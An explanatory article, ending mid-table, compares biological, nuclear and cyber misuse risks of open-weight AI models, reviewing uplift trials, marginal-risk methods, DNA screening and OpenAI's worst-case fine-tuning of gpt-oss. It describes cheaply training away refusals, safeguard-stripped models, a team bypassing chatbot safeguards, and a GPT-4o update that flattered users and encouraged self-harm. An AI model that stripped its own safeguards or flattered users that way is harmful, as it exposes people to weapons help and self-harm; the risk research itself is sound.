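# Cyber, nuclear and biological misuse of open-weight AI models: how the risks and the evidence differ

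## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to a user's input. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. Meta's Llama series, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.AI are open-weight. A closed model stays on computers under its developer's control. Users of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send requests over the internet and receive answers, but never get a copy of the model.

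Researchers and governments worry that people will use capable models to break into computer systems or to make biological or nuclear weapons. The developer of a closed model can watch for such misuse and cut it off, but a developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives up that control. How much this matters depends on what else an attacker needs, which differs greatly among hackers, bioterrorists and states seeking nuclear weapons.

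"Open-weight" is a more exact term for these models than the common "open source", because most releases leave out the training data and the training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) likewise requires only that the weights be widely available. The rest can stay private, and the licence may still forbid some uses. Intermediate arrangements, such as sharing weights only with researchers, can be fragile. Meta tried that with its first LLaMA model in March 2023, and the weights quickly leaked. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) therefore puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights, after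 which the developer cannot reverse the release.

Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data elsewhere, and users can adapt it to a language or task that its developer ignored. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

### What the developer gives up

A closed service surrounds its model with protections. The UK government tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sets out the ones that disappear at release:

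- Monitoring: the developer can no longer look through requests for signs of misuse.
- Classifiers: these are separate programs that screen requests on the way in and answers on the way out. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, but a user can simply leave them switched off.
- Account bans: there are no accounts.
- Later fixes: the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.
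- Withdrawal: the developer can stop offering the download. It cannot reach the copies already out.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last of these with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

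Closed models can also be misused, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself. Users trick closed models into answering forbidden questions, and some developers let customers retrain the models through a paid service, which can weaken the safeguards. Monitoring is also difficult because a request to find the flaws in a piece of code can look the same from an attacker as from the programmer who wrote it. A fair comparison sets an open release against the imperfect controls that closed services achieve in practice.

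Refusal training is one protection that remains in the weights when they are published. A developer trains the model on harmful requests until it declines them without any outside filter. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the early results. One team reversed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a large open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. Another needed only about a hundred training examples, and a third found that even harmless training data weakened the refusals.

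Those experiments used models that are now old, but the problem remains. In July 2026, AISI still called refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, also rules out treating refusals as a durable safeguard.

Once one skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, unskilled users need only download it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models altered specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can hope at best to make removal onerous. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data holds up better, though it also has limits. Testing only the model as released is therefore not enough. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced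 attacker could get out of the weights after retraining them.

### Who can run the largest models

Downloading a model is easier than running it. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published on 28 August 2026, has about 753 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes (16 bits) each, they fill 1,508 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, an article for a German trade site. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Compression, which stores each parameter less precisely, shrinks the model to 467 gigabytes at about four bits per parameter. The most aggressive setting shrinks it to 217 gigabytes but reduces its quality considerably. Cornelißen estimates that a desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, priced at a little over €10,000, would have just enough to load the four-bit version. For GLM-5.2, the previous model on the same base, Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2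 Locally with Unsloth* lists eight H200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, as the minimum at eight bits per parameter.

Tse and colleagues therefore see the risk from the largest open-weight models as concentrated among well-resourced actors. But people can run these models without owning the hardware, because cloud companies rent data-centre chips by the hour. Kapoor and colleagues give a price of $1.80 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia chip, in February 2024. Eight chips at three times that rate would cost about $43 an hour. By default, a developer does not see what people do with its model on rented machines. A company that specialises in hosting models knows which model a customer is running and could help the developer watch for abuse, but one that rents out only computing power may not know which model is running.

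Smaller variants of the big models need even less hardware. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, lists 100 gigabytes of memory as enough for the smallest version of GLM-5.3-Flash, and a less compressed version runs on desktop machines with 128 gigabytes.

Cornelißen argues that the release of GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can find the hardware to run it could also have found $20 for access to a closed model. This seems right about cost. But a closed model's provider can lock out even a paying user, and Cornelißen grants that the release changes this, since no provider can lock users out of GLM-5.3. This helps defenders too. The same article mentions a volunteer software maintainer whose commercial model had just refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own code.

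### Marginal risk

An irreversible release can still add very little danger. If a published model only repeats what a search engine already offers, an attacker gains almost nothing from it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore base their analysis on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. Their six-step method draws on threat modelling in computer security, and they use the automated search for software flaws to show what each step involves.

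1. Identify the threat. Who would do what, and with which resources? Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers have long had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and they need to find only one usable flaw.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not open everything.
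4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the answers to steps 2 and 3. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open-weight model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. They can use language models too, for instance to make a fuzzer cover more of a program.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

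They judged the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 to be low, but the assumption about stronger models has since become more doubtful. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws and written working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human guidance.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, against the six steps. Only the study of child sexual abuse imagery covered them all. In the cybersecurity study, Seger and colleagues discussed malware in broad terms without specifying who would use it or how common such attacks already were, and offered no evidence that open-weight models had contributed to any. In the biosecurity study, Gopal and colleagues identified a clear threat, that untrained people could obtain a pandemic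 virus. They did not discuss existing controls on buying materials, explain how such a person might proceed without a model, or compare the model's answers with what was already online. In a summary for Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, Kapoor's group called an MIT study that lacked such a comparison "a cautionary tale".

Because of these gaps, most of the work published by early 2024 could not show whether open-weight models added risk, though Kapoor and colleagues say the gaps do not make the studies wrong. The US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly concluded that year that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the models and to act later.

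Marginal risk has weaknesses as a guide to release. Kapoor and colleagues concede that it does not weigh risks against benefits and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. The choice of baseline causes more trouble in practice. When Thinking Machines decided to publish its model Inkling, it asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and concluded that they would not. That question is reasonable for one company to ask, but if every company asks it, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases compound. Ten releases that each raised a risk by 7% would nearly double it, even though each might pass the test. OpenAI relied on the same kind of comparison for gpt-oss. Its researchers explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they gave the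 added harm more weight than in earlier releases, because they could do nothing meaningful after publication.

### A chain of steps

Kapoor and colleagues also asked researchers to consider "the full supply chain for misuse", meaning everything that has to happen between a model's answer and an injured person or a broken system. Security analysts already break computer attacks into stages this way, with schemes such as the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. A simple formula captures the idea for any kind of attack:

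P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that the attacker gets through one step, given that they got through all the earlier steps. A model helps by raising one or more of the p's. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning the improvement in a person's performance at a harmful task from using a model. When estimating marginal risk, the starting value of each p must already include the help attackers can get from the internet and existing models.

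Take an attack with three steps. All the numbers here are invented.

| Step the model helps with | The other two steps | P before | P after | Ratio | Extra successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | 1,500 |
| 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.95 → 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2375 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 125 |

In the first two rows, the model gives identical help and makes success four times as likely. That means 1,500 extra successes in one row and three in the other, entirely because of a step the model did not affect. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so even making the other two steps in the second row certain could not raise the total above 0.001. In the third row, the model helps with a step that most attackers already pass, so perfect help there adds only about 5% to the total, however impressive the model's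 answers look in a test.

Modest help at several steps can have a large combined effect, since doubling the probability at each of three steps multiplies the total by eight. The p's also differ between attackers, so a model may greatly raise a novice's chances and do nothing for a government laboratory. Because each p is conditional, help at one step can change who reaches the next. A beginner who got through the first step only with a model's guidance may do worse at the second than the experts who used to get there alone. P describes a single attempt. At one chance in 10,000, a criminal who can try a million times for pennies is far more likely to succeed eventually than a group that needs years for each try. The formula also leaves out how much harm a success would do.

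Assessing the risk of hacking, biological and nuclear misuse means identifying the limiting step, the one that stops most attackers, and whether a model's output can make it easier. In a computer attack, the output can be the attack itself, since code and commands are text, so the limit may be the model's ability or how fast defenders respond. In biology, someone has to carry out the written instructions in a laboratory, and experiments are needed to show how far good advice can replace practice. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is highly enriched uranium or plutonium able to sustain a chain reaction. Text can't supply that material, though a model might help someone produce it.

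AI companies and governments often group nuclear and biological threats under one label, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines CBRN as a single group of threats with the potential for mass harm, and nearly all the safety policies that large developers have published set a threshold for it. The grouping makes sense for emergency planners, but it is less useful for judging what a model adds because it combines threats with different limiting steps. A pathogen copies itself, so a small sample can be enough, while uranium has to be mined and enriched. A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so its builder needs a source of radiation but no fissile material. A model that improves at virology can therefore raise a combined CBRN score without bringing anyone closer to a nuclear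 weapon. Thinking Machines reports that versions of Inkling trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new uplift on "CBRN and cyber tasks", but that statement covers at least five kinds of attack and gives no separate result for any of them.

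## Biological weapons: from written advice to laboratory work

A biological attack has five broad steps. The attacker plans it and chooses an agent, acquires the organism or the materials to make it, does the laboratory work, produces enough of the agent, and releases it so that people fall ill. Each step is harder for some agents than for others. An attacker who uses a toxin must make every dose, while a contagious virus multiplies in the people it infects.

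A language model can help directly with planning a biological attack, because a plan is text. It may also help in the laboratory by explaining a procedure or suggesting why an experiment failed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, points out that information is only one part of the chain leading to harm, which also requires someone to make and release a physical agent. At the end of 2024, the review found no detailed theory or data connecting better information with greater risk across the whole chain. Researchers have since produced some data, but they disagree about whether would-be attackers mostly lack knowledge or practical laboratory skill, which a model cannot supply through text alone.

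Past attacks fit either view. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the American research institute RAND (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), counts 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 attacks in 50 years of the Global Terrorism Database. The median death toll was zero. The report also mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attack with botulinum toxin failed because the cult did not understand the bacterium. Good advice might have corrected that, or the cult might have failed anyway for lack of practice.

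### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and that text conveys poorly. For example, a protocol may include the step "wait until the cells look healthy", which is little use to someone who has never seen healthy cells.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. Earlier researchers had distinguished expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, bodily skill such as a steady hand, and knowledge spread across a team. Jia and her colleagues instead ask how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to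 months to run a whole protocol reliably and years to diagnose undocumented failures. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and note that US universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

Those graduates had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. Their numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret. If the argument is right, though, and basic bench skills are no longer the limiting step, more depends on choosing the right method and spotting mistakes, and a model can give that sort of advice in writing.

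The most direct case for this view is RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), in which Brent and McKelvey argue that developers' safety tests are falsely reassuring because they assume that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal training in chemistry. From this case and earlier efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, they drew up a list of "elements of success" that a model can describe in words. They then questioned three 2024 models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

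That last result matters here because nobody can withdraw Llama 3.1 now that its weights are public. But the test measured the accuracy of the text, not how many readers could carry out its instructions. Although the Norwegian case shows that one determined amateur managed a difficult technical project, it was chosen for its success and cannot show how many others tried and failed. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living cells.

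### Planning exercises

In the early experiments, people wrote plans. In the 2024 RAND study, which used models from the summer of 2023, twelve teams of three played attackers in four invented scenarios. The attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots each. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

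Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), so a low score on either pulled it down. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it only 2.37 overall.

Plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team that knew how to bypass chatbots' safeguards, but Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's good biology mainly to careful reading of published papers.

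RAND compared four teams with eight, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Walsh (2024) made this criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and also objected that RAND had not named the models and had drawn conclusions about attacks from a test of planning. An OpenAI study from the same period asked people working alone to find the information needed for one scenario, and reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. Critics noted that its result would have been statistically significant without one correction in the analysis.

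RAND's study is also limited as evidence about open-weight models, because its null result partly reflects the safeguards of the time. The chat logs show that one chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. Someone who has removed the refusals from an open-weight model would not have this problem.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial using Claude with its safeguards removed. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using the internet either alone or with Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, its published report on testing the models, the internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The uplift from Opus 4 was 2.53-fold, compared with 1.53-fold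 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable and that fivefold would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was just under 2.8-fold. A fivefold uplift was impossible, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic had named an alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two scores, it was impossible too, because a perfect result would have given only 0.75. The thresholds were therefore less informative than they seemed, and Anthropic was sensible to rely on other evidence as well. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and reported substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process, though they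 also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

The two planning studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Models improved between the first study and the second. RAND's teams also had weeks to read, and most included someone with experience in biology, while Anthropic's participants had two days. A model that mainly saves reading time will look far more useful under a short deadline, which a real attacker may not face.

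Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would meaningfully help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons, so it released the model under stronger protections, AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes this as a precaution. The standard requires classifiers that block a narrow range of biological content. It also requires protecting the model's weights from theft, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. A developer that publishes its weights cannot meet either requirement. The research group Epoch AI reviewed developers' biological tests and found no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, mainly because the tests provide so little information. It still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified.

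### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio published in 2025, drew much of the attention to this subject. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, often with an image, and each gives a list of statements to mark true or false. An answer counts only if every mark is right. Random guessing on four statements would succeed about once in sixteen tries, and longer lists are much harder to guess.

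The expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. They could look things up but could not ask colleagues or use a language model. The best model at the time outscored 94% of them, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Claude went from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year. Anthropic considered the test saturated by the time it tested Opus 4, because the previous model had already outscored the experts.

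In another RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguished between new models because every new model passed them. The recent gains were concentrated in the hardest tasks, which the researchers consider the most relevant to real dangers.

Zhang's group, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested whether a model's knowledge helps the person using it. They used eight sets of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one longer task each under one of these two conditions. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

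Participants with models had about four times the odds of answering correctly (odds ratio 4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The proportional increase in accuracy was slightly smaller, from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' score. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert score, but did worse than experts on the molecular biology test.

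The exception to this pattern was a long virology problem for which the organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, because participants had the paper, they mainly had to read it rather than search for information. If so, much of the models' value lay in finding the right information. The evidence is weak because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

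The models alone often did better than the people using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% by themselves, while novices with access to them scored 25.3%. So even on a written test, users failed to draw on much of the models' ability.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial in which the research organisation Active Site tested 153 novices in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Earlier laboratory trials had been very small. In Anthropic's 2024 trial, eight people followed fairly basic protocols. Those with Claude did no better than those without it, but everyone did surprisingly well, which made Anthropic doubt that tacit knowledge was as large an obstacle as many believed.

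Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

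The first of the five tasks, measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, was a warm-up. The next three formed the core sequence and stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that gene therapists use as a carrier. The fifth was measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

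| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure. But there were only nine successes in total, so the interval in the first row is wide. The data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

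The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. A separate panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence against the large effect that the planners and forecasters expected, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

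Several secondary results point to a moderate effect. Participants with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. When the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that access to AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the main result.

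The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders, and each funder had a representative on the advisory board. AI companies have an interest in a reassuring result, but the public registration and blind assessment are fair protection against bias, and the paper describes its lack of statistical power in detail.

### Where the novices went wrong

Experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, using technical language and including the relevant facts. A beginner with a failing experiment has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong's group suggest that this difference explains part of the gap between the models' scores and the novices' results.

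The trial's records support them. Participants sent 23 prompts a day on average, but those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is the obvious way to ask how cells look. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to think less of them, and those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

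Some of the failures, however, had causes other than a lack of manual skill. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which starts at a computer, where anyone can choose which pieces to use and how to join them.

Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 29 had a design that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that 27 others used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, so those who didn't complete the task seemed to have failed at the bench, but many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones.

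If all 60 had started from a workable design and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the real number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a workable design may also have been better at everything else. Practical skill also still mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable design.

The transcripts show that mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice at this stage, and that badly worded questions made their answers much worse. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these consequential mistakes, and they expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested outperformed the median human expert on three related tasks, all done on a computer. Better advice will raise the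 odds of success at the design step, but we can still only guess how many more people would finish the whole sequence.

Other features of the trial could make its result either too alarming or too reassuring. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately, so nobody had to build a laboratory, evade suspicion or carry one product through every step. A real attacker would find it harder, but might have years instead of eight weeks and might not be a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and evaluate the answers. Active Site's data can't confirm or rule this out. Half of its participants came from biological fields, and the researchers found no sign that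 earlier experience of biology changed how much the models helped with cell culture. But the trial admitted nobody with real laboratory experience, so it provides little evidence about trained laboratory workers.

The results of trials like this also go out of date quickly. The models that the novices used were already outdated when the paper appeared in February 2026. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

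### What is known about open-weight models

Active Site blocked models from every developer except Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so its participants used only closed models. The results are still relevant to open-weight models, perhaps more than to the newest closed ones, because classifiers were off, as they would be for anyone running a downloaded model. If open-weight models trail closed ones by a year or less, people can now download a model about as capable as those in the trial, and few novices who used the trial's models completed the core sequence.

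Some direct biological tests of open-weight models are more useful than others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a common method that combines multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology with a check for refusals. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so for an open release the knowledge score is the mainly informative part. But knowledge scores overstated what novices could do in Active Site's laboratory. OpenAI went further by training gpt-oss to maximize its biological ability before deciding to publish it.

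Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a large open-weight model that the American company released in November 2026. It treats biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking separately, which is more informative than a single CBRN result. Before anyone alters it, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests across all the categories Reflection AI tested.

The risk added by an open-weight release is measured against closed models, whose safeguards were not strong in 2025. In Zhang and Knight's study, 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The researchers inferred this from what participants wrote about their work, so it doesn't establish that they found it easy. If people can get the same information from closed models with little difficulty, publishing the weights of an equally capable model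 adds less risk. The marginal risk of an open release therefore grows as closed services improve their classifiers.

### DNA synthesis screening

Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Many of these companies screen orders by using software to compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Staff then investigate any matches and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. This screening is the main control outside the model, and it works the same way whether the customer's plan came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It does not cover organisms that an attacker gets by other means.

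Screening by resemblance can miss a newly designed protein that works like a dangerous one without looking much like it. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had used AI protein-design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and that existing screening software missed many of them. The design tools could not be withdrawn because they were open source. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the makers of the screening software on an update, after which the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function. The study was done entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so the number that would have been harmful is unknown.

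Such design tools have required expertise to use, but language models may reduce how much is needed. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents for RAND and found that they could take the first steps in operating biological software. The researchers recommend targeted tests of whether agents can also carry out the designs. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, asking its models for DNA designs that would both work and escape screening. The models' designs met one requirement or the other, but never both.

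The law has lagged behind the technology. The US framework of 2024 required federally funded scientists to buy DNA from companies that screen orders, but did not place a general duty to screen on the companies. A presidential order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework, and the government's AI Action Plan that July again called for stronger screening. In September 2026, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a newsletter article by an American physician, still listed DNA screening among the gaps in US protection and said there were "no legal guardrails" against this kind of misuse.

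Gounder was writing about five cases that Anthropic had just disclosed, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations, which it could do because they took place on its own service. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, a company checking a DNA order might have been the first outsider with a chance to notice.

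## One model tested for both biology and hacking: gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it also reported an attempt to make the model as dangerous as it could. Its researchers trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, then compared them with other open-weight and closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this "malicious fine-tuning". A broader term is worst-case fine-tuning, which means training a model further before release to estimate what a hostile user could get out of the weights. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported only how often the released version refused harmful requests.

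OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes and ran the experiment on the larger, gpt-oss-120b. The same team put the same model through similar training for both domains, so the results allow a more direct comparison of biology and hacking than separate studies do.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI simulated the attacker using the training methods behind its own reasoning models, so the simulated attacker was probably better equipped than most real ones. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Eric Wallace, one of the researchers, as saying the aim was to estimate "a rough 'upper bound'" on the possible harm.

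In biology, OpenAI's "High" risk level means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Few novices have millions of dollars to spend on training, but they could download a version that a skilled group had already retrained. The group might not even intend harm. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI set the scope of that review to exclude accidents of this kind and attackers with more resources than it had assumed.

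The main technique for both domains was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions.

### What training did for biology

The researchers trained the biology copy to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public and private sets of biology questions. The researchers also made a set of laboratory protocols with errors inserted by o3, a closed OpenAI model, for gpt-oss to find. In early tests, gpt-oss had trailed human experts the most at finding such errors.

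Four tests provided the main results:

- Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions whose answers people usually learn from practice or from colleagues.
- Free response: long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.
- ProtocolQA: 108 questions that describe a published protocol containing a serious error and the failed result, and ask for the fix.
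- TroubleshootingBench: similar questions about 52 unpublished protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work.

The model scores below are percentages from an online summary of the charts in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The rival open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Browser added | Biology training added | Best rival open-weight model | o3 | Experts |
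|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Free response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
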